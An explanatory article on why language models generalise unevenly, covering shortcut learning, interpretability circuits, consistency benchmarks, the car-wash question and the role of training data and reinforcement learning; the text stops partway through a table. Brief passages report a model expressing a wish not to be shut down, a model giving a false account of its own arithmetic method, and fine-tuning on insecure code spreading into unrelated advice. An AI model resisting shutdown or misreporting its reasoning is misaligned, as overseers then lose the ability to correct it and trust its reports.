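# Why language models generalise unevenly, and whether understanding their mechanisms can guide training

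## What does it mean for a language model to generalise?

In machine learning, generalisation means performing correctly, or behaving consistently, on inputs that were not in the training data. A large language model is a program that produces text, and nearly everything people want from one depends on generalisation, because few users' questions appear word for word in its training data. Language models generalise unevenly, succeeding at some very hard tasks and failing at others that a person would call similar or easier.

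### How training works

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "so long and thanks for" assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and the rest to "your" and "that". To write a reply, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

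The probabilities come from a neural network, a very long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. (Strictly, the adjustable numbers are "parameters", and weights are the main kind.) Llama 3.1 405B, an openly downloadable model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters and learned from more than 15 trillion tokens. Activations are the numbers the network computes on the way from a particular input to its output, so they change with each input while the weights stay the same.

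Training adjusts the weights. At each step the network predicts a token, and the training program compares the prediction with the token that really came next. The usual measure of error is L = −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the right token: a p of 0.44 costs 0.82, a p of 0.9 only 0.11. For each weight w the program then works out how fast L would change if w changed, and moves w a small step the other way:

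w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. The gradient is the full list of these directions, one for each weight. Repeat this over trillions of tokens and the predictions become very good.

That first and longest stage is pre-training. Fine-tuning comes next and uses the same kind of step on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, which are scored, for instance by a program that checks mathematical answers. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers often save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training.

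Nobody writes a rule for addition or grammar into the network. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need only design the training process, and that they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

### One training set, many rules

Suppose a model trains on a single worksheet, always in the same order: 3 − 2 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2, 7 − 4 = 3, 2 + 2 = 4. After a while it gets every answer right. It may be doing the arithmetic, or it may be ignoring the problems and counting up by one. Its training accuracy is perfect either way, so we can't tell from it which rule the model has learned. Adding 5 + 0 as a fifth problem would not distinguish the rules, because both give 5, but adding 6 + 3 would, because a model that does the arithmetic would answer 9 and a model that counts would answer 5.

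Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, test real language models on nearly this puzzle. They give the model 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 192 − 189 = 3, then ask for 68 − 60. These examples are in the prompt and don't change the model's weights, but they are ambiguous in the same way. If the model answers 4 instead of 8, it has continued the count rather than done the subtraction.

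The same problem arises beyond worksheets. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, trained a tiny network on 1,200 strings of thirty ones and zeros. The network had to decide whether the first three digits contained an odd number of ones, and the other twenty-seven digits were irrelevant. There are 2³⁰ such strings, a little over a billion, and the training data fix the answer for at most 1,200 of them. Any way of answering the rest fits the training data equally well. At first the network used all thirty digits, got the training strings right and did no better than chance on new strings. After much longer training, the weights attached to the irrelevant digits shrank almost to nothing, and the network got the new strings right too. Researchers call such a late jump grokking.

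The outcome changed without any new data because the training procedure also penalised large weights, which favoured a solution that ignores most of the digits. Researchers call such built-in preferences inductive bias, whether they come from the training procedure or the design of the network. When several rules fit the data, some inductive bias must determine which one the network learns.

A network can memorise, learn a shortcut or learn a general rule. Memorisation is storing the answers to particular training examples. A shortcut, such as counting up the worksheet, is a pattern that gives the right answer on the training data but is not the rule that makes the answer right. A general rule also gives the right answer outside the training data. Memorisation needs a careful definition for language models. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) review a definition on which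 a model has memorised a training text if a prompt much shorter than the text makes it reproduce the whole. They also review evidence that models can piece a memory together from many overlapping passages, so exact repetition in the training data is not required.

Testing a model on new examples of the same kind as its training data will expose memorisation, but not necessarily a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules could separate these pictures, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or position. The network used position. It did very well on new pictures made in the same way, because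 position still worked there, but its accuracy dropped to guessing when the experimenters moved the shapes around.

Moving the shapes is a distribution shift, a difference between the kinds of input a model trained on and the kinds it receives later. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, express this as a difference in the joint probability p(x, y) between training and testing, where x is an input and y is its correct output. Because p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x), the difference can come from either factor. If p(x) changes, the model receives unfamiliar inputs, such as a worksheet whose answers no longer rise by one. If p(y | x) changes, the correct answer to a familiar input changes, as when an experimenter relabels every friendly film review as "negative" and expects the model to use the new label.

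Language models show the same indeterminacy with grammar. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports on models trained repeatedly from different random starting points. The copies all scored alike on sentences like those in training. On new kinds of sentence, some had settled on a rule about the linear order of words, some on a rule about how phrases nest inside one another, and some on neither. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposes defining this "underspecification" by the number of ways to fit the same data while making different predictions outside it.

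### Three meanings of the word

Most of the examples so far test a model on new cases of the kind it was trained on, such as training on some sums and testing on others. This is the oldest meaning of generalisation, and for decades researchers measured it by randomly splitting one dataset into a training part and a test part. Scores on such tests rose fast. Hupkes and colleagues recount that scores on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, went from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 in less than a year. Meanwhile, other studies found that top-scoring models failed when the genre changed, the sentences were longer or the same problem was stated slightly differently. The makers of the largest models also often keep their training data private, so outsiders cannot be sure that a test question is new to the model.

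People also use "generalisation" to mean transfer to new kinds of task, such as from mathematics to science. Wen and colleagues test this by giving models further training on mathematics and then examining them on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. This kind of transfer matters because reinforcement learning is comparatively easy on mathematics, where a computer can check results automatically, but much of the work that people would pay for has no such check.

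Generalisation can also mean that behaviour spreads from one setting to another. In an experiment that Wen and colleagues repeat at many checkpoints, researchers fine-tune a model on computer code with security holes, then ask it everyday questions, such as what to do about a husband one has had enough of. They check whether something the model learned from the bad code shows up in its marriage advice, rather than marking its answers against a key as they could with arithmetic. More generalisation of this kind is not always better, because a developer would want honesty to carry over from the training examples to everything else, but not the habits of a careless programmer.

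A model can do well on one of these and badly on another, so saying that it generalises well is not very informative unless we also say what it generalises to.

### Looking inside the network

Testing a model on new inputs shows which rule it has learned, but only for the inputs that somebody thought to try. Mechanistic interpretability instead examines the model's computation, and explains its behaviour by the internal parts that produce it. Sharkey and colleagues connect the field to generalisation through its working hypothesis that a model generalises when it uses the same computation for many different inputs.

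Addition makes a good running example. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, works out 36 + 59. They found features, which are directions or units in the activations that stand for something recognisable. One feature is active when the model is adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9. The features connect into a circuit, a set of parts that carry out one identifiable computation. In this circuit, one path estimates the rough size of the sum (somewhere near 92) while another works out that the last digit must be 5, and the two combine to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. This description was wrong, which is a fair reason not to rely on a model's account of its own method.

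Researchers need tools to find features because, on the usual view, a single unit of a network responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. Lindsey and colleagues used a close relative of it, with 30 million features. A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier that learns to read one property from the activations, such as whether the sum ends in 5. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

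To test whether a model uses the information in its activations, researchers change the activations. In activation patching, they copy activations from one place or run into another and see how the output changes. For example, they could run the model on 39 + 59, copy some of its activations into a run on 36 + 59, and see whether the answer changes from 95 to 98. If it does, those activations encode the last digit. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations to make some behaviour more or less likely. Adding a direction for "ends in 5" should make the model more likely to give answers ending in 5. Researchers can also use steering vectors to influence broader properties, such as the tone of a reply.

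The addition feature also gives an idea of what generalisation looks like inside a model. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model used it even in text that posed no sum, such as academic references and a table of astronomical measurements where the model had to predict the minute at which an observation would end. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model correctly predicted the year 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's founding. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction became 1998.

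A model can use a general computation and a shortcut together. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the same model went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and when the researchers swapped its Texas features for California ones, it answered Sacramento. They also saw a more direct route from the question to "Austin". *ADAG* (2026) applies a similar analysis to an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, where steering one group of features changed the answer from "Austin" to "Texas" and steering many other groups had little effect. Such analyses can be drawn as attribution graphs, with features as points and their influence on one another as lines. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that these graphs can separate parroting from something more like understanding, because in a model that merely parrots, the lines should run straight from the words of the prompt to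 the answer, with no intermediate concept.

The method has limits that affect any work built on it. Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. They also drew their graphs from an approximate copy of the model, then checked them by intervening in the real one.

Two questions remain. The first is why language models succeed so unevenly when all their abilities come from the same kind of training. The second is whether knowing the mechanism helps anyone train a better model, which isn't obvious. Gan and colleagues describe a field whose engineering is far ahead of its theory, and developers made that progress by choosing data, tasks and rewards without knowing which rules the network would learn. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues still listed better training as a goal for interpretability rather than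 an achievement.

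## How uneven are language models, and how is it measured?

In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, coined the term "jagged intelligence" for language models' mix of impressive feats and silly mistakes. Dell'Acqua and colleagues had written of a "jagged frontier" a year earlier, in a study of management consultants who used AI. Karpathy and Ilya Sutskever, another founder of OpenAI, have both attributed the pattern to what developers choose to train on.

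Researchers measure unevenness by asking a model the same question many times, or by changing the question slightly and checking whether the answer changes as it should. A collection of silly mistakes doesn't measure much, because any system that answers millions of questions will get some easy ones wrong.

### Right once or right every time

The largest recent test of this kind comes from Google. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) sorted failures that people had shared on social media into narrow skills, such as counting objects, and wrote new questions for each skill. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that the task was easy to explain, that people could solve it without expertise, and that a failure would look absurd. The test has 544 questions, grouped into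 families of four close variants. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

Of the 18 models tested, the top five got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. Given four tries, they scored 100% on the families of closely related questions. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants, they averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family scores ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent model to 80.1 for the least. So the best models can do nearly all of these tasks, but not consistently.

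The test contains only questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly, so it does not measure how often models fail on easy questions in general. This requirement was fairly easy to meet, though, since one wrong answer in twenty tries (five models, four tries each) was enough. The five models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were also older than the best ones tested in November. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* mentions significant progress on the test over the preceding six months.

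Using variants to catch shortcuts is an older idea. In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues built GSM-Symbolic, which turned school word problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers. The models of the time lost accuracy when only the numbers changed, and lost much more when a problem included an irrelevant remark. Many people took this as evidence that language models could not reason. Those scores are now out of date. Kelly and colleagues didn't rerun GSM-Symbolic, but their families of variants test the same weakness on newer models, and only about a quarter of the wrong answers were due to something other than visual perception. Giving models more time to reason helped far more with text and symbols than with pictures.

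### What repeated tries can show

Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering correctly on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance of five correct answers in a row is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

so a user who needs all five to be right will be disappointed almost one time in four.

A benchmark score is an average over questions, so a score of 95% need not mean this. If the model has a 95% chance on every question, it gets about 77% of them right on all five tries. If it always gets the same 95% of questions right and always misses the rest, it gets 95% right on all five tries. Let pᵢ be the chance of success on question i. Then the expected share of questions the model gets right on all k tries (written passᵏ) is the average of pᵢᵏ, and the expected share it gets right at least once (pass@k) is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. For a given average score, passᵏ is lowest when all the questions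 are equally hard for the model, so 77% is the lowest possible value for five tries at an average of 95%.

Real results are far above that minimum. In *EarthRecord* (2026), a benchmark on land changes in satellite images, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 226 questions three times each and was right on about 89% of tries. If every question had been equally hard, it should have got about 158 questions right all three times and almost none wrong all three times. It got 193 right every time and 20 wrong every time, with mixed results on only 13. Most of its failures therefore recurred on every try, and asking again would not have helped. GPT-6 Luna, which did much worse overall, had mixed results on 100 of the 226, so a single run would be a poor guide to which questions it can answer.

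Repetition can also separate models that look alike. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol on 25 solvable engineering problems. Their scores on the first run had overlapping margins of error, but over three runs Astra solved all 25 every time and Sol solved only 16 every time. (All these tests are of finished models. During training, accuracy can also swing from one checkpoint to the next.)

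### The car wash

The best-studied single failure is on a question that spread on social media in February 2026. The user wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there.

A tester posting as felix089, in *"Car Wash" test with 53 models* (2026), asked 53 models this question with no other instructions and made them choose one option. Forty-two chose walking. The tester then ran every model ten more times, and only five of the 11 that had been right were right consistently. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten. Opper's *10x run results*, the raw data from the test, include the models' reasons for walking, such as saving fuel and avoiding the hassle of parking. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this error salience bias, meaning that the models respond to the distance stated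 in the question and miss the unstated need for the car.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how the two considerations combine. They used seven open models, for which they could compute exact probabilities, and gave each answer a score:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means that the model leans towards walking. They varied the distance d from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If the need for the car settled the matter, the car-wash score would stay below zero and distance would make no difference. In all seven models, though, the car-wash curve had much the same shape as the coffee-shop curve and was merely lower:

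s_car wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ

The shift δ ranged from −2.0 to −10.1 across the models. The need for the car was therefore only one consideration, and a short enough distance could outweigh it. Six of the models favoured walking at short distances and switched to driving at between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, chose driving at every distance, but mainly because it had little preference for walking, even for coffee 10 metres away.

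An early version of this paper reported a more striking result, that the distance affected the score 8.7 to 38 times as much as the goal of washing the car did. This figure was widely repeated, including in R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*, an article about Stanford University's yearly survey of AI. Li and colleagues calculated it by replacing the distance or the goal with a contradictory phrase and comparing how far the score moved. With neutral phrases instead, the ratio ranged from 1.2 to 19. They now treat the ratio as only a rough indication and base their argument on the curves.

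They also point out that a model can give the right answer for a bad reason. It may choose driving because the car has to be at the car wash, or because driving is its safe answer to any question of this sort. Asking about a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card would tell the two apart. So they wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by a word or two. Changing "couch" to "lamp", for example, removes a hidden condition (a couch is too heavy to carry) and reverses the action people prefer. They ran each version seven times on ten models. The table gives results for four of the models and the human raters.

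| | Acts on the condition when it applies | Acts on it when it doesn't apply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score in the first column, which is all the usual kind of test measures, but it ranks fourth of the ten on the difference between the columns. The human figures are somewhat inflated because the same ratings were used to choose the test questions. Even so, only DeepSeek V4 Pro did better than the raters. The models also still showed the original type of failure. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose driving only 46% of the time on average. These models were available in July 2026, and stronger ones have come out since.

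The pairs also cast doubt on some apparent cures. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) tried a 100-metre version on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which got it wrong in all 20 tries when given only the question. Details about the user's car and where it was parked raised the success rate to 30%. Instructions to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering raised it to 85%. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), tested the same instructions on Claude Sonnet 4.6. On their own they worked in all 100 tries, but inside two longer prompts they worked in none of 20 tries and six of 20. Wording clearly matters, but both studies used only a question where driving is right, so the results can't distinguish better reasoning from a general push towards driving. Li and colleagues tried three general prompts on four models, using both versions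 of each question. Only one of the twelve combinations gave a reliable improvement, and it was small.

### Which gaps have closed

Some famous gaps have closed very fast. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, two of the best models in the spring of 2026. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in another, where it also used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines.

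Such scores can depend heavily on the set-up. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other preserves its hidden reasoning from one step to the next and compresses long histories. At the low effort setting, the model scored 17.5% in the first and 98.0% in the second. The lower score was largely due to limits on what the model could carry over between moves, but someone who saw only that score might have concluded that the model could not learn new games.

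Models have improved more slowly at vision. R&D World reports that the best model scored 50.1% on ClockBench, a test of reading clocks with hands, while people scored 90.1%. The same edition of the Stanford survey reports that the best models scored 93% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while expert validators scored 81.2%. The clock figure is from early 2026, and newer models may well have passed it, but models still had difficulty with simple pictures in the autumn. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested eight models on 2,876 visual questions checked to be solvable by people, and the best model got 65.6% right within three tries.

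Models' performance on real work is uneven too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, finish research tasks on their own. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The spread across types of work was larger than either rise. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. For broader categories in the same data, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

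These figures are valuable because the tasks came from people who wanted the work done, but this also makes them less controlled than a benchmark. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and may hand over harder ones as the agents improve. Part of the spread may also be ordinary difficulty, since watching a training run may be easier than writing serving code for people as well as agents. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks overstate what AI can do at work because they favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. If so, benchmarks probably also understate the unevenness, because they leave out the messier tasks.

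### Uneven by whose standard?

"Uneven" here arguably means uneven compared with a person. We call reading a clock easy because children learn it, and graduate physics hard because few people do. Language models learn from more text than any person could read, so there is no particular reason to expect the same tasks to be easy or hard for them. People would also look uneven by a machine's standard, since most can recognise a friend from behind but hardly any can multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads. Some tests build in the human standard. Kelly and colleagues, for example, kept only questions on which a failure would look absurd.

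Models' scores tend to rise and fall together, which supports the objection somewhat. A model that beats another on one benchmark usually beats it on most others, which is why a single index can summarise dozens of them. *CogGym* (2026) found a similar pattern within one benchmark, which compares models' judgements with those of people in published psychology experiments. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to match or fail to match people on the same experiments, and the paper concludes that difficulty belongs largely to the task rather than to the model. One could then argue that models have a fairly general ability, which is rising, but that tasks rank differently in difficulty for them than for people.

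Scores can correlate perfectly across models even when every model is uneven. If three models score 60, 80 and 95 on mathematics and 20, 40 and 55 on reading clocks, the two sets of scores correlate perfectly, but each model scores 40 points lower on clocks. If two leading models fail on the same experiments, that is mainly evidence that switching from one to the other won't help a user much.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has made a related argument about predicting one skill from another. When a person passes a hard exam, we can infer a good deal about their other abilities, because human skills occur in familiar combinations. Exams rely on this inference, but it may fail for a model. A correlation between two skills across models helps someone who has already tested many models on both, but is little use to someone who has seen one model do well at mathematics and wants to know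 whether to trust it with a floor plan.

Some evidence of unevenness does not depend on human judgments of difficulty. When GPT-5 answers the same question correctly seven times and wrongly three times, its failures can be compared with its own successes. The same comparison works for a variant that changes only the numbers, as long as one rule gives both answers.

Inconsistent answers to the same question make up a shrinking share of failures, at least for the strongest models. On EarthRecord, Claude Opus 5.5 had mixed results on 13 questions and was wrong every time on 20. Whether those 20 count as unevenness or just as hard questions depends on what we think should have been easy. People will keep judging that by human standards, since they have no other quick way to decide which work to give a model and how carefully to check it.

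## How far do training data and the choice of training tasks explain the pattern?

Pre-training data covers some subjects heavily and others hardly at all, so a language model may be good at whatever the data covers well. Developers then choose tasks for reinforcement learning, mostly ones where a computer can check the answer, and the model may improve mainly on those. Both explanations account for much of the unevenness, but they don't explain why a model needs so many examples.

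### A puzzle that is too easy

*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) describes an experiment small enough that we know everything the model trained on. Bhatia taught a small GPT, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, to solve the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. He generated a million random boards, solved them with an ordinary program, and trained the network to predict the next token of these solutions. Each training example gave the starting board as 16 tokens, then the tile to move at each step, then a full stop to mark the end.

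The model then solved 2,998 of 3,000 new boards. It can't have memorised the answers, because there are more than ten trillion possible boards. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move away from the solution, it made a few moves and then tried to move a tile that was stuck. It failed in the same way on a board that was already solved, where it only had to stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

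The reason is that random boards are nearly always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a training set of a million random boards would probably contain none. The training data therefore included almost no boards that are easy for people.

However, every solution in the training data passes through a board one move from solved. The network was therefore trained on the last move a million times, but always at the end of a long list of moves and never with the nearly finished board written out at the start. A person who can finish the puzzle can also finish one that somebody else has half solved. For this network, a nearly finished board given at the start was a different input from one reached through a list of moves, and training on the second did not help with the first. So we can't judge how well the training data covers a question just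 by counting examples that look similar to us.

### Likely answers and rare tasks

Nobody outside the companies that build large models can inspect the training data, so researchers test the explanation indirectly. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), the linguist Thomas McCoy and his co-authors reasoned that a system trained to predict internet text should be more accurate when the right answer is probable text, even if the task has nothing to do with probability. They also expected it to do better on common tasks than on rare variants. Their tests of several models supported both predictions.

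In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. One task was to decode a shift cipher, which moves every letter of a message a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The rule is the same whatever the message says, but o1 decoded 92% of messages when the hidden text was highly probable and only 47% when it was very improbable.

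o1 had much less trouble with rare tasks than older models did. It could form an acronym from the second letter of each word about as accurately as from the first, although it used far more tokens for the second-letter version. On harder versions of the tasks, the gap between common and rare tasks returned. For example, when all the words in a list began with "i", o1 was clearly better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order. Training on reasoning had therefore weakened the effect of task frequency without removing it. These scores are two years old, and current models may well get nearly all of these questions right.

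A more recent test shows a larger gap but is harder to interpret. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 80 programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11.2% in five obscure languages, even with the full documentation in the prompt. The code-sharing site GitHub lists about 685,000 projects under Python, but 2,028 under Brainfuck and 11 under Shakespeare, two of the obscure languages.

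However, people invented these languages to be awkward. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and a Shakespeare program takes the form of a play. Rarity also doesn't predict the scores very well among the five languages. The best result was in Befunge-98, which has 86 projects. The best score in Brainfuck was 6.2%, and every model scored zero in Whitespace, which has 125 projects. A cleaner test of rarity would use a language as rare as Befunge and as convenient as Python.

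Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, came closer to changing familiarity alone. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles and replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones, while preserving the logic. For example, the dead and injured still added up to the casualties if they had in the original. The text contained everything needed to answer the questions. All nine models reasoned less accurately about the invented versions when the answer depended on the replaced details. The largest drop, for one model on one type of question, was 15.7 percentage points.

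When the models got an invented version wrong, they rarely gave the answer that would have been right for the real one, which suggests that they hadn't been recalling the real answers instead of reasoning. Familiar material seems to make the reasoning itself go better, though Tighidet and colleagues don't claim to know how.

### Tracing answers to documents

Another way to test the explanation is to ask which training documents made a particular answer more likely. The direct method would be to remove a document, train the model again and compare, which is far too expensive. Influence functions estimate the result from the gradients instead:

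I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, f is the log-probability of the answer, and L(x, θ) is the model's error on document x. H describes how the error curves around the trained weights. The term −H⁻¹∇L estimates how the weights would shift if training gave the document slightly more emphasis, and multiplying by the gradient of f converts this shift into a change in the answer's log-probability. A positive score means the document made the answer more likely.

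Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) examines which training texts most influenced the outputs of models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In one example, a model had expressed a wish not to be shut down. The most influential texts for the smallest model shared phrases with this answer, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise irrelevant. Those for the largest model were about survival instincts and AIs with humanlike emotions. On a mathematical word problem, the top text for the small model only shared the word "clip", while the top text for the large one explained how to solve a similar problem. A small part of the data had most of the influence, but no single text had enough to suggest that the models were reciting it.

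In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) ranked five million pre-training documents by how much they influenced two models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical reasoning questions. The models had 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The answer to a factual question appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% of the time for the larger one. The answers to the mathematical questions almost never appeared there, even when they were elsewhere in the five million documents.

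Documents that influenced a model's answer to one mathematical question tended to influence its answers to others of the same kind. Many of the top documents for questions about the slope of a line showed how to calculate a slope, in formulas or in computer code. Coverage therefore seems to mean having the fact in the data for factual questions and the method for mathematical ones. This helps to explain how a model can solve a hard mathematical problem it has never seen.

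Ruis and colleagues chose kinds of mathematical problem on which the models were right at least 80% of the time, so we can't use these rankings to tell whether thin coverage causes failures of reasoning. The factual questions did include many failures, since each model got half of them wrong. The scores also rely on many approximations and estimate influence on the probability of an answer rather than on its correctness. In a check on a fine-tuned model, though, removing the most influential documents and retraining reduced accuracy more than removing random ones.

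### Training where answers can be checked

Reinforcement learning is a much larger part of training now than when most of these studies began. Karpathy wrote in *2025 LLM Year in Review* that it had taken up computing power originally meant for pre-training. Models stayed about the same size in 2025, while reinforcement learning runs became much longer.

In a November 2025 post reproduced by the site MarketNews, he argued that this is why progress is so uneven. A model can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic score for each one. Mathematics and programming meet these conditions, but strategy and creative work mostly don't, so in those areas developers must rely on imitation or hope that skills carry over from other tasks.

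*This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (Lee, 2026) compares models' uneven abilities to a familiar problem with robots. The company Figure taught a robot to walk in simulation, and the skill transferred to the real machine without changes. Floors are easy to simulate because they don't react. Hammering a nail transfers much less well, because small errors in simulating the grip and friction can teach the robot a technique that works only in the simulation. Lee likens programming and mathematics to walking, since the training environment runs code by the same rules as the real world, and the proof checker Lean can verify a model's mathematical work. Most office work involves other people, and he thinks nobody can simulate them well enough.

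But many of the tasks that models fail are easy to check. The car-wash question has a definite answer. A program could draw millions of pictures of clocks or coffee mugs and check whether a model reads the time or counts the mugs correctly. Models can be trained on tasks that are easy to check, but somebody still has to decide to do it. Karpathy accounted for this in a later post, also on MarketNews, by adding to his explanation how much attention laboratories give a task and how much money they expect from it.

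Sutskever suspects that benchmarks guide this choice too. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that companies have whole teams producing new reinforcement learning environments, and that these teams, probably without meaning to, take their ideas from the tests on which they want a new model to look good. He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, works through every known problem and becomes one of the best with another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks that models are like the first, only more so.

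This would explain why models that score highly on programming tests also show the behaviour he complained about, fixing one bug by introducing another and then fixing that by bringing back the first. Andrew Ng describes a similar training process in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. To make a model good at using a web browser, for instance, developers may have to build many simulated environments where it can practise a narrow set of tasks.

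Outsiders can't easily test this account because companies don't publish which tasks they trained on. Without that information, one can explain any strength or weakness by assuming the company trained a lot or a little for it. OpenAI's figures on its own research agents fit the account only loosely. The agents did better at communication than at building research infrastructure, even though code is easier to check than a message. The infrastructure tasks may just have been harder.

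### How far practice carries over

Training on a narrow set of tasks makes a model uneven only if it does little to improve performance on other tasks. A well-known result suggests that this depends on whether developers use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning (RL). *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on an 11-billion-parameter Llama model.

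One task was a card game in which the model had to combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included this rule. The model solved 11.5% of the test games before the comparison, 15.0% after reinforcement learning and 3.4% after fine-tuning with the same amount of computation. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right" in the test. It got 80.8% of steps correct before the comparison, 91.8% after reinforcement learning and 1.3% after fine-tuning.

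Chu and colleagues always fine-tuned the model before applying reinforcement learning, because without fine-tuning it gave long, rambling answers that they could not score. If they fine-tuned it too much, though, reinforcement learning could no longer undo the damage.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, got a very different result. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 mathematical problems, with solutions that included a larger model's long reasoning, including its false starts and checks. After one pass through the data, the model had improved at mathematics but not much at anything else, as earlier studies had found. They then kept training for eight passes, and scores in other subjects often fell at first, then recovered and ended well above where they had started. The table gives the final scores for different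 training data.

| Fine-tuning data | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
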